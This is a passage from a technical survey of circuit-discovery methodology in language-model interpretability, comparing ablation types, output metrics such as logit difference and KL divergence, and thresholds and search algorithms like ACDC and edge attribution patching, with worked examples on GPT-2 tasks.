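Heimersheim and Nanda prefer activations from corrupted prompts partly because these tend to keep the model closer to its normal states than zeros or averages do. Li and Janson think that closeness is the wrong standard. The other neurons in a layer nearly determine each neuron's value, so changing almost any component alone creates a combination that never occurs naturally. They would instead judge a replacement by whether it gives later layers false information, which can happen even when the model's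 state is natural. For example, an activation from a sentence about John may be normal and still make the model answer a different prompt as if it were about John.

A developer could also train the model with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, so the model learns to treat zero as missing information. Zero ablation would then measure the effect of deleting a component fairly well. But this produces a different model from the one the analyst wanted to understand. Li and Janson also expect such a model to spread each computation over more components, which would make its circuits harder to isolate.

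### Whether one ablation is the right one

Li and Janson call optimal ablation the canonical choice, in a certain sense. Their proof justifies this for the specific question of how well the model could do on the task if a component gave it no information about the input. Miller and colleagues hold that the test should match the kind of circuit, but that beyond this there is often no clearly correct method. These positions are largely compatible, because the formula for optimal ablation doesn't specify which set of inputs or which loss to use.

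If the inputs are all IOI sentences, the correct next word is always a name, and the fitted constants can encode that just as averages do. The resulting circuit may then leave out the mechanism that decides to output a name. An analyst who wants to include that mechanism has to fit the constants on more varied text or use zeros. The proof doesn't help with that decision, since it only compares replacements for a given set of inputs and a given loss.

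In X-Proportion, a small setting determines whether the positional edge belongs to the circuit. If the analyst allows a separate constant at each token position, the constants can encode the positions and the circuit doesn't need the edge. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* uses one constant for all positions, which can't encode them, so the circuit includes the edge.

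## Choosing the metric

Ablating part of a language model changes the logits of every token it could output next (about 50,000 in GPT-2). A metric reduces these changes to one number. Each metric leaves out some changes and gives more weight to others, so a part that looks essential under one metric can look irrelevant under another.

### Four common metrics

Let $\ell_t$ be the logit of token $t$, $r$ the right answer and $w$ a chosen wrong answer. The logit difference is

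$$\text{LD} = \ell_r - \ell_w$$

Logit difference compares the model's score for the right answer with its score for one particular wrong answer and ignores every other token, so the choice of wrong answer matters. In IOI, the wrong answer is the repeated name. *Distilled Circuits* (2025), which compares a language model with a smaller copy trained to imitate it, uses the last element of the input as the wrong answer for tasks such as continuing a sequence of numerals. The metric then measures whether the model moves on to the next numeral or repeats the last one.

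The probability of the right answer depends on all the logits:

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{\ell_r}}{\sum_t e^{\ell_t}}$$

It rewards anything that shifts probability to the right answer, whichever tokens lose it.

KL divergence doesn't require a right answer. It compares the full model's probabilities $P_M$ with the probabilities $P_C$ after the ablation:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_M \,\|\, P_C) = \sum_t P_M(t)\, \ln \frac{P_M(t)}{P_C(t)}$$

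The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Every token counts, but tokens to which the full model assigns high probability count most.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of inputs on which the right answer has the highest logit:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_t \ell_t(x_i) = r_i\right]$$

It ignores any change that leaves the top answer in place, however large.

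Suppose a model has only three possible outputs and gives "Mary" a logit of 3, "the" 2 and "John" 1. Part A adds 2 to the logits of both names, part B subtracts 1.5 from "John", and part C subtracts 1 from "Mary". Ablating each part alone has these effects:

| Ablated part | Drop in logit difference | Drop in P("Mary") | KL divergence | Top answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.41 | 0.45 | "the" |
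| B | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | "Mary" |
| C | −1 | −0.18 | 0.10 | "Mary" |

If an analyst keeps only the most helpful part, that part is B under the logit difference and A under probability or accuracy. KL divergence also ranks A first, but it gives C a positive score like the others, so the score doesn't show that C works against the right answer.

Metrics can also disagree because probability isn't linear in the logits. If we consider only the two names, the probability of "Mary" is $1/(1 + e^{-\text{LD}})$. When the logit difference drops from 6 to 4, this probability falls from 0.998 to 0.982, a loss of 0.016. When it drops from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27, a loss of 0.46, and the top answer changes too. The logit difference drops by 2 in both cases, but the second loss of probability is almost 30 times the first.

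Measuring probability instead of logit difference can reverse the ranking of two heads. One head might act only on sentences where the logit difference is 6, and ablating it lowers the difference to 4. Ablating another head might lower the difference from 0.5 to −0.5 on sentences where the two answers are nearly tied. The first head has the larger effect on logit difference, but the second has about 16 times the effect on probability (0.24 against 0.016).

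### Zhang and Nanda's comparison

Zhang and Nanda (2023) published an early systematic test of these choices, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They ran GPT-2 small on 500 IOI sentences and restored one attention head at a time (denoising). They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

They corrupted the second "John" either by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, or by adding Gaussian noise to its token vector. For each corruption, they measured the effects with logit difference, probability and KL divergence, which gave six lists of heads. Researchers number heads by layer and position within the layer, both counted from zero. Heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7 appeared in all six lists, and the table shows the five that appeared in only some. A plus means that restoring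 the head helped, a minus that it hurt, and a blank that the test did not detect the head.

| Head | Role in the published circuit | Swap, logit diff. | Swap, prob. | Swap, KL | Noise, logit diff. | Noise, prob. | Noise, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | + | + | + | + | | |
| 8.10 | Steers name movers away from "John" | + | + | + | + | | |
| 3.0 | Detects the repeated name | | | | + | + | |
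| 0.10 | Detects the repeated name | | | | | − | − |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | − | | − | − | − | − |

A head's score under KL divergence can be negative here because the experiment restores heads in a corrupted run, and restoring a head can move the output further from the clean output.

How much the corruption mattered depended on the metric. The two logit-difference lists share seven of eight heads, a Jaccard overlap of 0.88. The overlap is 0.63 for the KL lists and 0.44 for the probability lists. The most surprising result is the negative score for head 0.10, because Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise had largely destroyed the head's normal attention behaviour, so they attribute the negative score to the corruption.

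All six lists missed two of the three name movers. The researchers found both when they replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names and left the second "John" unchanged. With this corruption, the logit-difference list included all three name movers and both negative ones, but none of the heads that steer them. It shares only three of nine heads with the list from swapping the second "John", an overlap of 0.33. Under the same random-name corruption, the KL divergence list included the three name movers but neither negative head, and the probability list included only head 9.9. In these experiments, changing which token was corrupted altered the logit-difference list more than switching from swapping to noise did.

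Probability misses negative heads because it can't fall below zero. After the swap, the average probability of the original right name is 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. Head 11.10 caused a drop of 0.022, short of the 0.027 cut-off for detection. Noise left the right name with a probability of 0.13, so restoring the head could lower it further. With three unrelated names, the probability was 0.0005, too low for either negative head to register, although the logit difference still revealed both. Ablating parts of the clean run instead mostly avoids this problem, because the right name then starts at a probability of about 0.5, which can rise or fall.

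The researchers also studied factual recall in GPT-2-XL, using 145 pairs of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about a temple in Kyoto. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and compared the effects at the last and middle tokens of the subject. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping its subject, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the two metrics disagreed about which position mattered more. An earlier study had used noise and probability to argue that models recall facts at the last subject token. These results show that the support for that idea was partly due to the metric, though they don't refute it.

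Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, consider KL divergence reasonable and advise against probability. Their lists of heads can't establish which heads belong to the circuit, because they judge those lists against the circuit that Wang and colleagues published. Makou and colleagues point out that no combination of method and metric in Zhang and Nanda's work recovered all of that circuit.

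### How to choose

Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, because this takes little compute compared with running the model. Agreement between the metrics is stronger evidence than any one of them alone. When the metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. The logits are nearly a linear function of the residual stream, so a head that always lowers the logit of "John" by 1 contributes 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other heads do. In contrast, they note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

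The logit difference can still mislead, because it also rises when the wrong answer's logit falls. Suppose it is 3 on the clean input and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that only damages the model, making both answers equally likely, raises it from −3 to 0. That counts as recovering half of the behaviour, even though the patch has restored no information about which answer is right. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the two answers separately as well.

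They also consider the logarithm of the right answer's probability a good metric. It responds to relative changes, so it can reveal a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01, which is small in absolute terms. But it levels off once the right answer is the model's top choice, and it can't distinguish a head that promotes "Mary" from one that promotes names in general.

When accuracy is the metric, all the credit goes to whichever component happens to push the right answer into first place, even though many components usually contribute. In a GPT-2 medium example about the location of the Eiffel Tower, the rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15 and didn't respond to any other change. The probability jumped around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. An analyst could therefore name either layer as the place where the model produces the answer, depending on whether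 they used rank or probability.

Heimersheim and Nanda think that accuracy suits a different stage, when the analyst tests whether a finished circuit gets the answer right. They expect all metrics to agree at that stage, which is too optimistic for circuits with a narrow purpose. In the three-part example, a circuit without part A has the same logit difference as the full model but answers "the". This disagreement between metrics is useful because it shows that the circuit chooses between names but doesn't include what makes the model output a name.

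### Scores outside the usual range

Analysts usually express the metric as a percentage of the full model's value, and this percentage can exceed 100 or fall below 0. Both happened in an experiment by Conmy and colleagues on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The full model's mean logit difference is 0.48. A 258-edge circuit that their search algorithm found scored 0.58, or 121%. A 37-edge circuit that they reconstructed by hand from an earlier study scored −1.6, or −333%.

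Scores above 100% often come from leaving out components that make the right answer less likely. The meaning of a negative score depends on the formula. If the analyst divides the circuit's logit difference by the model's, a negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one. In the normalised form, it means that the circuit does worse than the empty circuit, in which every part is ablated. For example, if the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 0.2 for the circuit, the simple ratio is 5% but the normalised score is −9%. The circuit still gives the right answer a slightly higher logit, but by a smaller margin than the empty circuit does.

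Negative normalised scores occur in practice, meaning that the selected edges together perform worse than no edges. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports scores for IOI circuits in GPT-2 that contain 5% of the edges. With a fast gradient-based search, a circuit found on passive sentences scored −0.52 on passive sentences, and one found on sentences with three people scored −0.85 on sentences with three people.

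### The order of averaging

The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether the analyst averages over sentences before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, a ratio of 89%. Dividing first gives 75% for one sentence and 200% for the other, a mean of 137.5%.

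Wang and colleagues averaged first to get their 87%. When Miller and colleagues divided first, they got substantially higher percentages for the same circuit.

Averaging first weights each sentence by the model's own logit difference. In the example, the sentence with a logit difference of 4 has eight times the weight of the one with 0.5, so the result mostly reflects sentences on which the model is confident. Dividing first gives all sentences equal weight, but a single sentence with a logit difference near zero can dominate the mean.

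Neither order measures how closely the circuit follows the model from sentence to sentence. In the example, the circuit is 1 too low on one sentence and 0.5 too high on the other. These errors partly cancel in the averages, leaving a gap of 0.25, but their average size is 0.75, a third of the model's mean. An analyst can report the average error size or the spread of the individual scores. Miller and colleagues recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average. KL divergence avoids this problem because it is never negative, so errors on different sentences can't cancel.

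### Matching the model or doing the task well

A circuit that scores 120% does the task better than the model but is an imperfect copy of it. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the analyst wants a circuit that does the task well or one that reproduces the model's behavior. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers use the word "faithfulness" for both aims, and often search for a circuit with one aim in mind and then test it for the other.

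They therefore defined two scores for their benchmark. Let $f(C_k)$ be the normalised faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model's edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

They estimate the areas by computing $f$ at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.3 at nearly every size and another's have 0.9, the first method has the better CPR (about 1.3 against 0.9), but the second has the better CMD (about 0.1 against 0.3).

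*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding the parts that make a model good at a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does to produce a behaviour, including unwanted behaviour. CMD is the better fit for a safety audit because an auditor needs to know about components that push towards wrong answers.

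The two scores also rate search methods differently. One method in the benchmark learns which edges to keep by minimising the KL divergence from the full model. It was competitive on CMD but less so on CPR, as expected of a method optimised to preserve the model's behaviour, including its weaknesses.

Of the four basic metrics, logit difference, probability and accuracy measure how well a circuit does the task. They measure how closely the circuit matches the model only if the analyst compares the circuit's value with the model's and penalises differences in both directions. KL divergence measures the match directly. CMD does too, but Mueller and colleagues compute it from logit differences, so it covers only two tokens. In the earlier example, a circuit without part A would get a perfect CMD score at that size, despite a KL divergence of 0.45. Mueller and colleagues say that no metric is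 perfect and that the metric helps define the task.

Recent papers still mix the two aims. *IBCircuit* (2026), which finds circuits by limiting the information that passes through the model, scores IOI circuits by logit difference, where larger is better. For two other tasks, it uses the KL divergence from the full model, where smaller is better. A circuit that outperforms the model would therefore score well on IOI but poorly on the other tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports only CMD in its comparison on the benchmark, so those results measure only how closely a circuit matches the model.

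### Changing the metric during a search

So far the metric has judged single parts or finished circuits. It can have a larger effect inside an automatic search, which makes thousands of decisions with it. Conmy and colleagues tested this with their algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which tries removing each edge in turn. With $C$ as the current circuit and $C'$ as the same circuit without the edge, ACDC removes the edge for good if

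$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_M \,\|\, P_{C'}) - D_{\text{KL}}(P_M \,\|\, P_C) < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. They then replaced KL divergence with the metric from each task's original study. For IOI and the Python task, this was a form of logit difference. The third task, called Greater-Than, asks GPT-2 small to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and its metric is the probability of later years minus the probability of earlier ones.

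They ran the same comparison with two other algorithms, one that uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep and one that scores parts from gradients. The table shows how well each search recovered the edges of the published circuit over a range of thresholds. A score of 1 is perfect, and a random ranking would get about 0.5.

| Search | IOI, KL | IOI, task metric | Greater-Than, KL | Greater-Than, task metric | Python, KL | Python, task metric |
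|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Learned selection | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.937 | 0.942 |
| Gradient scores | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.805 | 0.821 |

With the task metric, ACDC's scores fell sharply on IOI and Greater-Than, to around chance. On the Python task the scores hardly differed, although the paper's text describes the task metric as an improvement there. The gradient-based search did slightly better with the task metric on all three tasks, so the results don't favour one metric for every algorithm.

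When ACDC searches for a circuit with a high logit difference, it removes every edge it tests that lowers that difference. The resulting circuit can be far better at the task than the full model. Conmy and colleagues found small IOI circuits with logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. These searches did not find the negative name movers at any threshold. With KL divergence, ACDC did find them, but only at a very low threshold, where the circuit had 443 edges and included several heads that the original study hadn't identified.

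The researchers also tried making the search match the model's logit difference instead of maximising the circuit's, but this was unstable. In one early run that used logit difference, the circuit's value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the model's was 3.55. When the circuit's value is above the model's, a matching rule discards helpful edges that it would keep if the value were below, so whether an edge survives depends on when the search reaches it. Another rule kept any edge that changed the logit difference by more than the threshold in either direction, and on IOI it did even worse than maximising.

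Conmy and colleagues concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed metric they had tried. This is compatible with the advice to trust the logit difference when an analyst examines heads one at a time, because its sign shows which heads help and which hurt. But using the logit difference in an algorithm that discards edges one after another can lead the algorithm to discard every edge that hurts.

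KL divergence can also become infinite when the computer rounds very small probabilities to exactly zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports this problem, for example in the language model Pythia-160M. The paper uses logit difference for tasks with single-token answers and probability difference for the rest. Where KL divergence could be used, it led to qualitatively the same conclusions about how much circuits vary.

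Rounding also affects finite values. Most edges barely change the output, so their KL scores are tiny. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compares scores from standard software with more precise calculations and finds that the software's scores below about one millionth are often wrong and sometimes negative. The median edge score was 9 × 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2 small and 3 × 10⁻⁸ in GPT-2 medium, so rounding affected the larger model more. The errors hardly changed the ranking of the most important edges, but they did affect which low-scoring edges passed a threshold.

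## Choosing the threshold and the search procedure

After choosing an ablation and a metric, the analyst can measure the effect of any edge. Few effects are exactly zero, so the analyst also needs a threshold for deciding which are small enough to ignore. They need a search procedure too, because GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, too many to test every combination. The common algorithms apply the threshold differently, so a value chosen for one can't be carried over to another.

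### Deleting edges one at a time

ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, deleting each edge whose removal raises the KL divergence by less than the threshold τ. It tests every edge with the earlier deletions still in place.

The threshold τ limits how much each deletion can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. The full graph has a divergence of zero, so the final divergence is the sum of the changes from all the deletions. The rule only guarantees that this sum stays below τ times the number of deletions. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with τ = 0.095 on the small model that completes Python documentation, and the resulting circuit had 34 of the 1,377 edges. The rule would have allowed a divergence of up to about 128, which is too high to be a practical limit, but the actual divergence was 1.2.

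The number of edges kept at a given τ also depends on the ablation. With τ at 0.067 and the logit difference as the metric, ACDC kept 98 edges when it replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs and 177 when it replaced them with zeros.

The order of the tests can also affect the result. ACDC normally tests a component's inputs from later layers to earlier ones, and within a layer from the highest-numbered head to the lowest. The head numbers are arbitrary labels, but on a task where a two-layer model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, Conmy and colleagues got better results by starting with the lowest-numbered head.

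### Estimating every effect at once

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a much faster method called edge attribution patching (EAP). It runs the model once on the clean input and once on the corrupted one, then computes gradients, which indicate how quickly the loss changes as each activation changes. The score of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

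$$s(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean run. The loss can be any metric with its sign reversed so that higher is worse. If the corrupted input would move an activation by 2 and the loss rises by 0.3 per unit, the score is 0.6. The analyst averages the scores over many pairs of inputs, sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $n$, so the threshold is now a number of edges.

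The score assumes that the loss changes linearly between the clean and corrupted values. Syed and colleagues compared scores with true effects on the Python task and found a weak fit (R² = 0.27). EAP also can't use KL divergence, because KL divergence is at its minimum on the clean run and its gradient there is zero for every edge.

Hanna and colleagues addressed both problems with EAP-IG, which borrows a technique called integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over $m$ points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one:

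$$s(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted inputs. They used $m = 5$, and found that even three steps gave similar results.

The top $n$ edges may not form a working circuit. A component can have an outgoing edge among them but no route from there to the output, so it can't affect the answer. Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit from the output, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already included. Some components may still have no incoming edges and receive only corrupted input, so they remove these afterwards. On a task about matching verbs to their subjects, this clean-up left no edges in the EAP circuits when 100 or 200 were requested, and 807 when 1,000 were requested. EAP had given a low score to the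 edge from the token vectors to the first MLP, which the task requires.

### Learning which edges to keep

Other algorithms train a mask, a set of adjustable switches with one for each edge. Training rewards the masked model for behaving like the full one and penalises it for every edge it keeps. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, describe two such methods, Edge Pruning and DiscoGP. Edge Pruning replaces the activations on switched-off edges with corrupted-input values or averages, while DiscoGP uses zeros. In simplified form, the training loss is

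$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges, $l_e$ is the number that training adjusts for edge $e$, and $\sigma$ maps $l_e$ to a value between 0 and 1. DiscoGP adds a completeness term.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ now acts as the cut-off. Switching an edge fully on adds $\lambda/|E|$ to the loss, so keeping the edge lowers the loss only if it improves fidelity by more than that. This resembles ACDC's τ, but training adjusts all edges together and can switch one back on after switching it off. $\lambda$ has no natural value either. When Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier method that learns a mask over components, they ran it with $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 250. If the trained switches end up between 0 and 1, the analyst also has to round them, which requires a second cut-off.

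### Stopping at a target

Another approach fixes the share of the behaviour that the circuit must recover and lets the circuit's size vary. *LAWFUL* (2026) describes a search that starts with an empty circuit and repeatedly adds the component that brings it closest to the full model's score. It stops when the circuit recovers a target share, from 30% to 90%. A late addition can make an earlier one unnecessary, so the search then tries deleting components in eight random orders and keeps the smallest result. It repeats this for each target in turn, deleting only components added since the previous target. Removing any one of the remaining new components would then make the circuit miss its target, but an entirely different set of components might be smaller.

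### When either of two parts is enough

The choice of search procedure matters most when parts are redundant. Suppose a model's output is max(A, B), and A and B are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Ablating either part alone leaves the output at 1. A method that scores each part by removing it from the intact model correctly gives each a score of 0, but it then drops both, and the resulting circuit outputs 0.

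When ACDC ablates whichever of A and B it visits first, the output doesn't change, so it deletes that part. Ablating the other part then reduces the output to 0, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit is {A} if ACDC visits B first, and {B} otherwise. A search that adds parts until it reaches a target also stops after one, because either part restores the whole output. With a moderate penalty per part, training a mask favors keeping one part over keeping both or neither, and random variation in training can determine which one.

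For gradient methods, the result depends on how the network computes the maximum. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B), which equals max(A, B) when both are 0 or 1. On the clean input, A and B are both 1, so 1 − A − B is −1. A small change in either has no effect on the output, and EAP scores both as 0. If A and B rise together from 0 to 1, the output depends on each of them until both reach 0.5. EAP-IG averages over that path and, with many steps, gives both a score of about 0.5 in absolute value, so it keeps both or drops both. Conmy and colleagues tested other methods on the toy model before EAP and EAP-IG existed. ACDC recovered one of the two inputs, an older gradient method recovered neither, and a learned mask recovered one along with several unnecessary parts.

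Order can matter even when the parts aren't exactly equal. Suppose the output is the larger of A and B, which are 1 and 0.95 on the clean input, and the search deletes a part if the output drops by less than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a search that tests A first deletes it, because the output drops by only 0.05, and then keeps B. A search that tests B first keeps A instead. With a threshold of 0.01, the search keeps A in either order. A looser threshold can therefore make the outcome depend on the search order, as well as shorten the list of parts.

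Makou and colleagues think this happens in trained language models, where many edges can be removed individually without breaking the computation because it has other routes. When a search deletes edges one by one, small differences in the inputs can change which of these edges it keeps.

### Moving the threshold

On the Python task, Conmy and colleagues raised the threshold τ from 0.005 to 0.095, which shrank the circuit from 258 edges to 34 and removed a head that the original study had described as useful but not essential. The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the original study's hand-made circuit and, like it, assigns the wrong answer a higher logit on average, with a mean logit difference of −1.7. The threshold that best reproduced the hand-made circuit was therefore a poor choice for reproducing the model's behaviour.

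On IOI, a run with τ = 0.0575 kept nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit. The 443-edge run that recovered the negative name movers used τ = 0.00398. That run also split each head into its query, key and value inputs, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole difference between the two circuits.

Syed and colleagues tried every possible value of $n$ and recorded what share of a published circuit's edges EAP found and what share of the remaining edges it wrongly included. Over the whole range, EAP matched the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This comparison measures how well EAP ranks edges, but an analyst studying a new behaviour still needs a way to choose $n$. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved the match on the Python task, but it required setting a second threshold.

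Hanna and colleagues wanted circuits with 1–2% of GPT-2 small's edges, or roughly 325 to 650, that recovered at least 85% of its performance. They tried sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 if none of the smaller circuits was faithful. On IOI, circuits based on exact measurements of each edge soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8. With the logit difference as the loss, EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 0.6 and never reached the target in this range. In another task, the model completes phrases such as "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness on this task at 2,000 edges, while EAP was only halfway. Whether a circuit reaches an 85% target can therefore depend on the search method, even with the same model and task.

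### Scoring a method at many sizes

Mueller and colleagues average CPR and CMD over ten circuit sizes (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the edges) so that the choice of threshold doesn't decide which method wins their benchmark. To compare different kinds of circuit, they count a whole component as all of its outgoing edges. Circuits made of whole components therefore score poorly, because each component uses up so many of the allowed edges.

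However, the averaging gives large circuits much more weight than small ones. Both scores are areas on a scale where size runs evenly from 0 to 100%, so half of the area lies between the last two sizes, 50% and 100%. Circuits of up to 2% of the edges, the kind that analysts most want to study, account for only 2% of the area. A method whose circuits recover nothing at any size up to 2% but match the model perfectly from 5% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.03, where 0 is perfect. EAP and EAP-IG both have that score on IOI in GPT-2 small. CMD can identify methods that fail over most of the range, but an analyst who wants a small circuit has to check the scores for small sizes separately.

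The benchmark also shows the limits of measuring each edge separately. On IOI in the small model Qwen-2.5 0.5B, ranking edges by their exact individual effects gave a much worse CMD (0.49) than EAP-IG did (0.02). Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because exact measurement is so slow that they used fewer examples. They also note that ablating edges separately may not predict the effect of ablating them together, as in the max(A, B) example. The learned mask they tested does consider edges jointly, but it wasn't the best method overall.

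### Reproducing a behaviour and removing it

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour without containing everything that could produce it. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured both properties as circuits grew. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active at a time, which makes individual neurons easier to interpret. Weight-sparse transformers, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead set most of the connections to zero. Either kind of sparsity can make circuits more compact, but Korznikov and colleagues still had to choose where each circuit should end.

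For each of 16 prompts, they ranked neurons by their effect on the probability of the next word and added them to a circuit one by one, up to 50. At every size, they computed

$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}} \qquad\qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}$$

where $P_{\text{full}}$ is the full model's probability for the word, $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability with all neurons outside the circuit set to zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability with the circuit's own neurons set to zero. $F$ measures faithfulness and should be close to 1. They call $C$ completeness, and it should be close to 0. This differs from Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, which compares the circuit and the model after the same heads are missing from both.

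With 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits had an $F$ of at least 0.95, but only 11 had a $C$ of 0.2 or less. The table shows how many neurons some of the circuits needed to pass each test.

| Next word | Neurons until F ≥ 0.95 | Neurons until C ≤ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 | more than 50 |
| read | 10 | more than 50 |
| chase | 13 | 39 |
| eat | 11 | 11 |
| table | 19 | 4 |
| cry | 15 | 3 |
| paper | more than 50 | 18 |

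Three neurons alone were enough for the model to complete "She brushed her hair and looked in the" with "mirror" at 96% of the word's normal probability. Removing those three from the full model still left the word at 90% of its normal probability. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such cases to redundant pathways. In the max(A, B) example, the circuit {A} has an $F$ of 1, but its $C$ is also 1 because B still produces the output when A is removed. Adding B to the circuit leaves $F$ unchanged and lowers $C$ to 0.

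The opposite happens when a behaviour needs several parts at once. If the output is min(A, B), ablating A alone destroys it, so {A} has a $C$ of 0, but $F$ is also 0 until the circuit includes B. This may be why the circuit for "table" passed the completeness test with 4 neurons but needed 19 to be faithful. Although faithfulness levelled off sooner on average, nine of the 16 circuits passed the completeness test first. An analyst who stops at a faithfulness target may therefore leave out many neurons that could produce the behaviour, and one who stops at a completeness target may have a circuit that doesn't work by itself.

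### Cut-offs in attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced the attribution graph, a different kind of circuit diagram that describes how a model arrived at a particular output for one prompt. Most of its nodes are features from a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the MLP layers and approximates their output with a small number of active units. The full graph is too large to read, so analysts rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until these account for a set share of the total. They then prune the edges in the same way. If five nodes have 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5% of the influence, a cut-off of 80% keeps three of them and a cut-off of 60% keeps two.

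Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, tested how sensitive these graphs are to the two cut-offs. He pruned the same graphs in nine ways, combining strict cut-offs for nodes with loose ones for edges and the reverse. One setting kept 60% of the influence among nodes and 99% among edges, while another kept 90% and 95%. The average Jaccard overlap between two settings was 0.33 over 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 over 20 prompts for Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh chose the settings to differ, so two analysts with similar habits would probably agree more than this. Some of the disagreement must also come from differences in the size of the pruned graphs.

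Parekh proposes keeping only the edges found under every setting. These consensus graphs were about 40 times smaller than the union of the graphs from all settings. Copying the activations of their nodes from one prompt into another moved the output towards the first prompt's answer 57% as far as copying the activations of every node found under any setting. Copying the same number of random nodes moved it 20% as far.

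An edge's stability under pruning may be less informative than it seems. In a grid of 25 settings, edges that survived every setting had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived only one, but this is largely expected because the cut-offs were based on influence. In a smaller test, stability correlated only weakly with the effect of ablating an edge (rank correlation 0.29).

### Whether any threshold is principled

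An analyst can choose the threshold by plotting faithfulness against circuit size and stopping at the knee, where the curve bends and further edges add little. This choice is still partly arbitrary, because the position of the knee depends on how far the plot extends. Suppose a circuit of $n$ edges has a faithfulness of $n/(n + 100)$. A common method places the knee where the curve is furthest above a straight line between its two ends. If the plot stops at 1,000 edges, the knee is at 232 edges and a faithfulness of 0.70. If it extends to all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the knee is at 1,705 edges and a faithfulness of 0.94. The curve also depends on the search procedure, as Hanna and colleagues' IOI results show.

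Makou and colleagues ran ACDC at eleven thresholds from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, looked for the circuits with the best trade-off between size and performance, and then applied explicit limits on accuracy, KL divergence and size. This is more transparent than judging by eye where the trade-off curve bends, but the limits are also thresholds that have to be chosen.

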